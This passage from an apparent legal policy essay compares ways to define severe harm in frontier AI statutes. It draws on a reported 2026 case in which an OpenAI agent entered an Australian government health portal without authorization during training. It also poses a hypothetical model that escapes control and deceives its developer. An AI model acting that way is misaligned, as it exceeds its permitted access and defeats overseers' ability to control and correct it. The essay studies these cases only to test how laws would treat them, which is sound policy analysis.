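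Scope thresholds have aged much faster. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* traces the threshold of 10^26 computing operations to a 2023 US executive order, issued when no model on the market had crossed it. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to do so. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

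The threshold is also becoming underinclusive. Developers can now derive a small model from a large one and keep much of its ability with a fraction of the computing. Many newer models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a measure of training computation doesn't count.

How well a numerical threshold holds up depends less on its age than on what it measures. Computing power is only a proxy for danger, and advances in AI change the relation between the two. A count of deaths can't become outdated in the same way, because deaths are what the law is trying to prevent.

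A financial threshold lies somewhere in between, because it doesn't depend on technology but inflation steadily lowers its real value. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, $1 billion in 2035 will buy what about $744 million bought in 2025, and by 2049 it will buy less than half of what it did in 2025. The definition will gradually cover smaller losses, although nobody decided that it should. The nuclear regulator's criteria from 1968 still use $5 million in total damage as a sign of an extraordinary accident, even though American prices have risen about ninefold since then.

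Inflation also changes how the two thresholds compare. If the official value of a statistical life grew by 4 percent a year from $13.7 million in 2024, it would pass $20 million in 2034. After that, 50 deaths would represent more harm than $1 billion in damage, whereas they now represent less.

The list of dangerous conduct is more likely to become outdated as AI changes, because it reflects what worried people in 2025. The drafters kept some parts general, so the list will still cover new types of cyberattack. But if a model helped people cause mass deaths in a way that involved no listed weapon, the definition might not cover that risk until the legislature amended it.

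Standards can go out of date too. "Expert-level assistance" could mean the help of a biologist who works without AI, or of one who uses it all day. On the second reading, the threshold rises with every generation of models. A model in 2030 could then give far more dangerous help than any model did in 2025 and still fall short of what experts can do with their usual tools. A court could avoid this by comparing models to experts without AI, but it would have to choose a date or a set of permitted tools that the statute doesn't specify.

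The standard of "meaningful" human oversight could weaken in a similar way. Someone who oversees 500 AI agents for eight hours has less than a minute for each. Today a court might find that this oversight isn't meaningful. If most companies worked like this in a few years, a court that looked to normal practice might accept it, and the definition would cover fewer autonomous acts just as such acts became common.

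The exclusion for public information may also shrink the definition, because AGORA's text requires only a source "other than a foundation model". Suppose a model works out a dangerous protocol and a user posts it on a website. If the website counts as a separate source, the next model that gives out the protocol is repeating public information, and the risk from that output no longer counts, even though the protocol is just as deadly.

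A "single incident" was easier to picture when one person used one model for one task. A developer or customer can now run thousands of copies at once, and those copies may make the same mistake in different places on different days. The question of whether linked events count as one incident may therefore come up far more often than the drafters expected.

The EU's definition avoids some of these problems by referring to the most advanced models instead of a fixed list of abilities. Maldonado approves of this because the category moves with the frontier. But the definition can also exclude risks that are still severe, because a systemic risk must be specific to frontier-level capabilities. Suppose a model that could help someone start an epidemic is at the frontier in 2026 but far behind it in 2030. Under a literal reading, its risk would no longer be systemic, even though the epidemic would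 kill just as many people. Officials might find a way around this reading, but the definition's flexibility creates the problem.

### Harms that a count misses

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, nearly all of them in crashes that kill one or two people. A law that covered only single incidents with more than 50 casualties would apply to almost none of these deaths. AI could also do harm through many small incidents, for example if criminals used a model to steal $2,000 from each of a million people in separate frauds.

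Officials could count this harm over time, as public health agencies count deaths from a disease. A legislature could replace "a single incident" with "any period of 12 months" and set a higher number. But it would be difficult to decide how much of the total to attribute to AI. Some of the million victims would have lost money to ordinary criminals anyway, and the criminals who did use AI might have used five different models. A qualitative definition would let officials act without an exact answer, but they would still need some reason to blame one developer rather than another.

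Other harms build up without identifiable victims. Kasirzadeh's examples include AI misinformation that gradually destroys trust in democratic institutions and an AI arms race that makes war more likely. Such harms come about through long chains of events, and each step has causes besides AI. Anthropic's early policy excluded them because it counted only devastation that a model "directly caused". SB 53 goes further and covers harms to which a model materially contributed, but it still requires casualties or property damage from a single incident.

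A count is particularly unsuitable for damage to institutions. Suppose a model floods the courts with forged evidence until judges no longer trust any recording. Nobody has died and no property has been lost, and a legislature could hardly specify in advance how much loss of confidence is too much. The EU's reference to "society as a whole" could cover such a harm. In practice, though, Maldonado explains that the EU's Code of Practice narrows systemic risk to four subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Forged evidence might fit under manipulation, but other slow damage to institutions might not fit anywhere. An open definition therefore has less of an advantage if the people applying it settle on a short list.

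California law may treat a loss of control differently before and after anyone is hurt. Suppose a model copies itself to outside servers and does nothing for six months. The state's planning duty could cover this from the start, because a company must assess the risk that an escaped model will later contribute to a catastrophe. The reporting duty is narrower. The developer might not have to tell the state until the model hurt somebody, unless the model had deceived the developer to escape.

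### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how seriously a government may take an event with almost no countable harm. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website with data about Australia's public health insurance, and opened public and non-public files. No criminal had directed the agent, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) explains that the company's models had accessed Australian government websites without authorization during internal training and evaluation.

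Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, heard nothing from OpenAI until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on September 23. The next day Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". The files contained aggregated medical statistics, and the agent had not seen any individual's medical data. But Marles described OpenAI's lateness in reporting the breach as utterly unacceptable, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

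The government's response was out of proportion to the damage. It set up a taskforce, and PM&C, the prime minister's department, reviewed how prepared the country was. By November the government planned to create an AI safety regulator and make AI companies report hacks, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also planned "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

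The breach would almost certainly have fallen below every threshold in California's definition. Nobody died or was injured, and copying some statistics caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI probably would not have had to report it as a critical safety incident either, because breaking into somebody else's website isn't enough unless the agent also deceived OpenAI in the way the statute describes.

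A standard would have allowed an official to find that the breach had a "significant effect on public safety", but wouldn't have required it. The official could have said yes because an agent that breaks into a health portal during a test might break into a hospital's systems next time. But the official could also have said no because the acting prime minister thought the impact was minor.

The Australian government's response to an AI‑driven cyber incident gives some reason to doubt that an open-ended definition would help officials recognize new kinds of harm. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that existing procedures worked well for malicious cyberattacks but were not designed to identify novel incidents like this one. Officials were unsure whether the breach was a new kind of incident, so the government did not consider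 its wider implications early on. They had no casualty threshold to mislead them but still had trouble seeing why the event mattered, and an open-ended definition would have relied on the same judgment.

PM&C considers the breach significant less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness. Aviation authorities treat near-collisions in a similar way. When two airliners pass within 100 feet of each other, investigators can learn a lot even though there was no damage, and they want to know why it happened because the next pair may collide.

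The case also doesn't show that the breach itself was severe. Much of the government's anger was about the delay, and a prompt private warning from OpenAI might have caused far less alarm. A new regulator may be a response to embarrassment as well as danger.

PM&C recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of AI safety matters, including misaligned behavior and cyber incidents involving AI agents. This duty could depend on what an AI system did rather than how much harm followed. A developer would have to establish that its agent had entered a computer system without permission, which is usually much easier than forecasting deaths. A simple rule of this kind could still cover the Medicare breach.

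Without a test of severity, though, the regulator might receive far too many reports. Agents could break minor rules constantly, for example by reading a page that a website asks automated visitors to avoid. If developers sent 10,000 such reports a year and each took two hours to review, the work would occupy about ten full-time officials. The regulator would need some definition of seriousness to separate a break-in at a government portal from an ignored request on a shopping site. That definition could be based on the kind of system the agent entered or the safeguards it bypassed, rather than on a count of casualties.

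### Is the definition meant to be narrow?

Defenders of the state laws can answer that the laws' definitions exclude most harms on purpose. Maldonado argues that frontier AI laws should stay focused on models with exceptional risks, while other laws deal with harms from the way people use AI. Colorado has a statute on automated decisions, California has rules on the same subject, and Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act. On this view, laws like these should cover a job lost because of a biased algorithm, so frontier AI laws don't need to.

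Broader definitions would also have drawbacks. Maldonado describes overinclusive scope thresholds as a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose risks far from catastrophic, and an overinclusive severity definition would have a similar effect. If a company had to treat biased hiring, online scams and engineered epidemics all as catastrophic risks, the team that studies epidemics might have to spend most of its time on the other two. The company's published safety framework would probably become longer and harder for outsiders to check.

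This is a good answer for harms that another law covers. Discrimination and misuse of personal data have victims who can complain and agencies that can investigate. It also works fairly well for an accident that kills 40 people, because their families may be able to sue under ordinary accident law even though California's planning duty doesn't apply. But those lawsuits come after the deaths, which a safety plan is supposed to prevent.

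The answer is weaker for harms that grow slowly. A law against fraud punishes the criminals who run a million small scams, but it may not require anyone to assess whether the next model will make such scams ten times cheaper. The law may leave a similar gap for damage to courts or elections when each false recording is too minor to prosecute.

It is weakest for something like the Medicare breach. The laws Maldonado lists cover how people use AI systems, but OpenAI's agent entered the portal while the company was still training and testing its models. No customer had deployed it to make a decision about anyone. Ordinary computer crime laws might apply, but they are mostly written for people who mean to break in. Three months after the break-in, the government could not yet say which law, if any, the company had broken. Marles said the taskforce would examine whether the breach was illegal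 under Australian law and whether that law was still adequate as AI became more capable.

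## Can one definition combine a rule and a standard?

A count of deaths stays meaningful as AI changes but misses events like the Medicare breach. An open phrase can cover such events, but developers have to guess what it means. Lawmakers can try to get some benefits of both by putting a number and an open phrase in the same definition, or by enacting the open phrase and letting an agency set the numbers.

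### Ways to mix them

A presumptive rule applies unless there seems to be good enough reason to depart from it. The EU AI Act's computing threshold of 10^25 operations works this way, though it concerns scope rather than severity. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate a model that used less computing. Crossing the threshold is therefore sufficient but not necessary, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Under a similar definition of severity, a court could treat any incident with more than 50 deaths as severe unless the developer gave a good reason not to. The number gives everyone a provisional answer, and the parties pay for a longer argument only if one of them disputes it.

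Lawmakers can also start with a standard and attach numbers to it. The numbers may be examples, like the 50 deaths in OpenAI's definition of systemic risk. They may also create a safe harbor, which exempts cases on one side of a line and applies the standard to the rest. For example, a law about "grave harm to the public" could exempt any incident with fewer than five injuries and less than $10 million in damage, so people could tell without a lawyer that a minor accident was exempt.

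Examples help only if they involve similar degrees of harm. The sentencing law in *Johnson v. United States* listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives before its phrase about "serious potential risk". The Supreme Court found that the list gave judges little help, because those crimes differ so much in how dangerous they are.

A definition that joins a number and an open phrase with "or" covers more than one that joins them with "and." In May 2024, California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed later that year, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough computing to perform as well as such a model did in 2024. The final version kept the computing threshold, dropped the performance test, and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the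 earlier wording guarded against underinclusiveness by giving models two ways to qualify, while the later wording guarded against overinclusiveness.

A definition can join a numerical rule and a standard with either "or" or "and". "More than 50 casualties or comparable harm to the public" would cover every event with more than 50 casualties, as well as a model that ruined the courts' ability to trust evidence. "More than 50 casualties and grave harm to the public" would exempt every event with 50 or fewer casualties. It would also exempt a stadium rush in which 51 people broke bones, because the harm to the public would not be grave.

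Lawmakers can also leave a term open in the statute and let an agency make it precise. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives the example of federal pesticide law, which defines a "pest" partly as any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one. Lawmakers can instead enact a number and let an agency revise it, as the EU AI Act does with its computing threshold.

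A law can also require a number to be adjusted for inflation, so that it changes without a new decision each time. Congress requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to adjust for inflation, at least every five years, the amount each reactor operator may have to contribute after an accident. Congress didn't do the same for the $5 million damage criterion, which hasn't changed since 1968. The AI definitions in California, New York and Illinois have no inflation clause either. With one, the $1 billion threshold would rise with prices and keep covering losses of the same real size.

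### How specific should each level of law be?

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for deciding how detailed each legal requirement should be. Its "principles" work much like standards, in that companies interpret them and regulators then judge case by case whether the companies' conduct was consistent with them. The method covers legislation, regulations written by agencies, and voluntary standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, with each level normally adding detail to the one above. It takes one requirement at a time, because a single law may need precise wording in one place and loose wording in another.

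Four questions determine the most specific wording that a requirement can bear:

- How well do people understand the risks?
- Is it clear what behavior would reduce them?
- How important is legal certainty?
- How well do the companies' incentives match the law's purpose?

Another four determine who should supply the detail:

- How much expertise and information does each body have?
- How often will the requirement need updating, and how hard is that?
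- How well do the body's own incentives match the law's purpose?
- Can the bodies above it supervise its work?

Schuett and colleagues designed these questions for duties such as testing models and securing their weights, but the questions also work quite well for the parts of a severity definition. Applying them suggests giving different parts to different bodies. A legislature can choose between 50 deaths and 20, because that choice takes little knowledge of AI and seldom needs revisiting. An agency is better placed to define "expert-level assistance" and keep the definition current, because the term's meaning depends on biology, on what current models can do and on which tools experts use. For "material" risk, a legislature could decide what odds of a catastrophe are too high, and an agency could decide how developers should estimate those odds.

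"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends that regulation of frontier AI in general start with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and outside experts would closely watch how developers comply, perhaps with some officials permanently based in the companies' offices. Governments would also urgently build up their own expertise. The law would probably become more rule-based as good practices emerged. Some requirements could be rules from the start, such as a list of the information developers must report about their models.

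This advice depends on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still immature.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

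Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be better if some of these are wrong. They are also unsure what the mismatch of incentives implies, because a company that puts profit before safety may interpret a principle too generously but may also look for loopholes in a rule. Close supervision matters so much in their proposal because, without it, companies would decide for themselves what a principle requires, and they have the most reason to decide badly.

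They cite nuclear power as a field in which the law became less specific over time. American regulators began with detailed requirements for reactors. These failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island but still seemed too burdensome, and from the 1990s regulators moved toward principles. They note that the comparison is imperfect, because the military developed nuclear technology and regulators at first knew more about it than industry did, whereas AI companies know more about AI than regulators do.

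The recommendation still leaves the problem of defining severity. An "acceptable" level of risk is itself a standard, so somebody has to decide whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of 60 deaths is acceptable.

The laws that have taken effect or passed since then follow the advice only in part. EU law comes closest, because it imposes a general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks and lets the Commission evaluate models itself. The state laws require developers to write and follow safety frameworks, but not to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and they give officials little power to reject a weak framework. Illinois will add annual audits, but the auditors check whether a developer has complied with the act. The agency rules planned in the FRONTIER Act would supply more of the middle level.

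New York moved toward specific wording sooner than Schuett and colleagues recommended. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the original RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments addressed this complaint by aligning the act with California's.

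### What statutes and regulations can each do

A statute is hard to pass and therefore hard to correct, but it has more democratic legitimacy than a regulation and can survive legal challenges that a regulation would not. An agency can write a more detailed definition, use its specialists and make changes more easily. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that Congress can combine these advantages by enacting a basic definition and empowering an agency to write a more technical one under it.

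An agency has to stay within the statute. If a law sets the threshold at more than 50 people, the agency can explain which injuries count but can't lower the threshold to 20. Since *Loper Bright*, agencies also have less room to interpret vague words. In 2011 a court let the Department of Energy treat motors of up to 3 horsepower as "small electric motors", although manufacturers objected to anything above 1 horsepower. A court today might not allow that. A legislature that wants an agency to define "grave harm" should expressly give it that power and specify whether it may change only the figures or also what they measure.

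American export controls show why the second point matters. In the 1990s they defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon met that definition, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, so revising the number would not have been enough, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. The final version of SB 1047 had a similar weakness, because it would have let an agency change the computing thresholds but not the $100 million cost threshold. As computing became cheaper, the cost of powerful models could have fallen below that threshold, and only the legislature could have brought them back under the law.

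Agencies are also slow to make rules. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, answer them and then wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. The White House reviews the most important rules, which typically adds several months. Van Arsdale and Frazier report estimates from six months to more than four years for a new rule, with averages of 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration.

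Suppose an agency starts to revise a figure only when it goes out of date, and each new version stays current for two years. If a revision takes 1.5 years, the figure in force will be out of date 43 percent of the time; if it takes 3.5 years, 64 percent. Minor changes may be faster, and Congress can set deadlines or let a rule take effect before the comments come in. Agencies can also skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on exports of AI chips to China.

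A lawmaker can set a placeholder that applies until an agency writes its own definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to define which models companies had to report, and set a threshold of 10^26 training operations until it did. The department had proposed a definition but not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so only the placeholder ever applied. SB 1047 would have kept its original thresholds in force if the agency responsible for updating them had missed its deadline.

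Congress can also define a term by reference to a document that someone else updates. Federal law defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, including future editions. An agency's regulation, by contrast, has to name a particular version. An AI statute could refer to future editions of a technical standard for testing whether models can help make pathogens. The definition would stay current without new legislation, but the standard-setting body, which might depend heavily on the industry for its experts, would partly decide what counts as severe.

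### How the EU defined a significant cyber incident

European cybersecurity law started with an open definition and later added figures. The European Union (2022) adopted its NIS2 directive in December of that year. Article 23 requires companies in many sectors to report "significant" incidents. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe operational disruption or financial loss for the company, or considerable damage to other people or organizations. The most important companies can be fined if they fail to report an incident because they misjudged whether it was significant. Member states must set the maximum fine for these companies at no less than €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

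The figures came 22 months later, just as national laws under the directive were due to take effect. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) applies to certain digital businesses, including cloud providers, data centers, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. For them, an incident is significant if it meets any one of several criteria. The general ones include:

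- a direct financial loss to the company of more than €500,000 or 5 percent of its yearly turnover, whichever is lower;
- the death of a person, or considerable damage to someone's health;
- the theft of the company's trade secrets;
- a break-in that appears malicious and could cause severe operational disruption.

An incident qualifies if it could cause the loss, death, damage to health or theft. A company with €6 million in turnover has to report a loss above €300,000, while any company with €10 million or more has to report a loss above €500,000. Other criteria apply to particular businesses. For example, a cloud provider must report a complete outage of more than 30 minutes, or limited availability for more than an hour that affects over 5 percent of its EU users or over 1 million of them, whichever is smaller.

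The European Commission also explained how to count financial losses and affected users. Losses include lost revenue, overtime, legal advice and compensation to customers, but not fines or insurance premiums. A company that can't tell how many users an outage affected must use its estimate of the possible maximum. SB 53 has no equivalent rules for its $1 billion threshold.

The regulation also defines when linked incidents count as one, whereas SB 53 relies on the words "single incident". Minor incidents count as one significant incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together exceed the financial threshold. If one software flaw cost a large cloud provider €200,000 in each of January, March and May, the provider would have to report the €600,000 loss. This test adds up only one company's losses, but lawmakers could adapt it to a campaign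 in which an AI model attacks hundreds of companies through the same flaw.

The mixture still includes standards. "Considerable" damage to health and "severe" disruption are open to interpretation. The regulation doesn't cover hospitals and power companies, so they still have to interpret the directive's general wording or any guidance from their own governments.

For the businesses it does cover, the regulation's preamble calls the criteria exhaustive, although member states may adopt stricter rules. If a new kind of incident at a cloud provider met none of the criteria, there might therefore be no general phrase to cover it. The criterion for break-ins already looks likely to miss some incidents, because it requires suspected malice. It might not apply if an AI agent entered a cloud provider's systems during a test, as OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, and the provider learned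 that nobody had meant any harm.

NIS2 is better evidence for adding figures to a reporting duty than to a planning duty, because a cloud provider can time an outage but a developer can't measure the deaths that a future attack might cause. For a planning duty, an agency might do better to specify which test results make a risk "material". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does something similar to the NIS2 regulation by naming risks that signatories must treat as systemic, but it is voluntary.

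### Who can update the state definitions?

California's yearly review covers only the law's scope definitions, so it won't keep the severity definition current. The state took public comments on the scope definitions until June 1, 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

Even for the scope definitions, the department can only recommend changes. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final law lets only the legislature do so, which is a slower way to update the scope thresholds.

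New York and Illinois left more room for revision. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the state's new AI office to publish a yearly report, starting in 2028, that can recommend changes to any part of the act. The Illinois General Assembly requires a similar report starting in 2029. These reports could propose a different casualty figure or a longer list of dangerous conduct.

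New York's office can also adopt regulations "as needed" to implement the act. It could plausibly use this power to explain what makes an injury serious or a risk material, though the act doesn't expressly require it to define either term. It couldn't change the figure of 50 people. If it did explain "material", developers would have clearer guidance in New York, but the term might mean something different in California.

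### Four drafts and five cases

Four short invented drafts show how a definition's form affects particular cases. Each would be part of a duty to report severe incidents to which a frontier model materially contributed.

1. Pure number: An incident is severe if it kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
2. Pure standard: An incident is severe if it does grave harm to the public or reveals a serious danger of such harm.
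3. Presumptive rule: An incident is severe if it exceeds the figures in the pure number, and otherwise it is not, unless clear evidence shows that the figures badly misstate the danger to the public.
4. Statute plus agency figures: The statute repeats the pure standard and tells an agency to list the incidents that meet it.

Suppose the agency's list includes incidents with more than 10 deaths, more than $1 billion in losses, or more than 5,000 injuries from the same cause within 12 months. It also includes any unauthorized entry by an AI agent into a government computer system, and any loss of control over a model for more than an hour.

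| Case | Pure number | Pure standard | Presumptive rule | Statute plus agency figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen made with AI help kills 60 people | Severe | Severe | Severe, with little room for an exception | Severe |
| People steal $6 billion with some help from an AI tool | Severe | Probably severe | Severe, unless the developer shows that AI added little to the danger | Severe |
| An AI product causes 10,000 small injuries over a year | Not severe | Unclear | Not severe, unless an official shows that the figures mislead | Severe |
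| An AI agent breaks into a state system and does no harm | Not severe | Unclear | Not severe, but an official could argue for an exception | Severe |
| A model escapes control and has done no damage yet | Not severe | Probably severe | Not severe at first, but with a strong case for an exception | Severe after an hour |

All four drafts cover the pathogen, so the choice of form hardly matters for an obvious disaster. It matters most for the escaped model. The pure-number draft excludes that case because nobody has died, although it may be the most urgent of the five. The presumptive rule can cover it, but only after someone has gathered clear evidence of the danger, which may take longer than the escape.

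The $6 billion theft is a test of whether a definition covers too much. If the AI tool made only a modest contribution, the government may learn little about AI from a report. Only the presumptive rule has an exception for such cases. The exception makes the rule fit better, but using it would require the kind of investigation that the Binance theft would need, and the numerical threshold was meant to avoid such investigations.

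The 10,000 minor injuries are hard to classify under any draft that leaves room for argument. The Department of Transportation values a minor injury at 0.3 percent of a death, so together they are equivalent to 30 deaths. That is below a threshold of 50 deaths but above the agency's threshold of 10. A court applying the pure standard could reasonably decide either way.

The comparison is biased toward the agency's list, which seems to do best because it gives a definite answer in every case. I wrote the list with the five cases in view, but a real agency would have to write it before they happened. If the agency had considered only deaths and money, its list would have missed the last three cases, as the pure number does. Even my longer list would miss a model that filled the courts with forged evidence, which the pure standard and the presumptive rule could both cover.

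### What each mixture costs

A presumptive rule is cheap only if people seldom dispute the presumption. In the earlier invented example, a standard added $16 million in costs over 500 consultations, while working out a rule added $5 million. Suppose that arguing over an exception adds $40,000 to a consultation, compared with $32,000 for applying a standard, because the parties must apply the rule's figures before they can argue about departing from them. If someone raises an exception in 10 percent of consultations, the disputes add $2 million, bringing the presumptive rule's total to $7 million. At 55 percent, the total is $16 million, the same as for the standard.

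The wording of the exception therefore matters as much as the figures. "Unless the circumstances justify a different result" would invite an argument in almost every case. Requiring "clear evidence" would discourage weak arguments, but it may also protect a developer when the evidence about a new danger is still thin. Lawmakers also have to decide who may use the exception. If only developers can, officials can't use it to cover the escaped model. Reserving it for officials would mean that a developer whose forecast is below the figures can't be sure it is exempt, and that one whose model played a trivial part in a large theft can't ask for an exception.

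A safe harbor causes fewer disputes because nobody can argue about the cases inside it. But it also exempts some small incidents that reveal a large danger. The Medicare breach would have fallen within a safe harbor for incidents with few injuries and little damage, so lawmakers might want to exclude break-ins by AI agents from such a safe harbor.

Numeric examples are easy to write but resolve less uncertainty than a safe harbor. A developer that reads "grave harm, such as more than 50 deaths" knows that 60 deaths would qualify but not whether 30 would. A court might treat the example as a rough minimum, even if the legislature meant it only as a clear case.

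An agency that writes figures needs staff. California's justice department expected to need about $2 million a year for eight people to review incident reports and enforce SB 53, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) analysis. Writing and revising figures is different work, but suppose it costs the same, or $10 million over five years. That is $6 million less than the $16 million cost of the bare standard in the example. But if the agency takes two years to produce its figures, developers will hold 200 consultations under the bare standard while they wait, which adds $6.4 million. The mixture then costs $16.4 million, slightly more than having no figures. Placeholder figures in the statute could avoid much of this added cost.

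Companies also have a reason to keep lobbying if an agency can revise the number. A developer that fails to persuade the legislature to set the threshold at 100 deaths can try again with the agency every year. Lawmakers could limit this by letting the agency choose only within a range, such as 20 to 60 deaths, and by requiring it to publish its reasons. An inflation clause removes this reason to lobby once the legislature has chosen the index, but it corrects only for rising prices.
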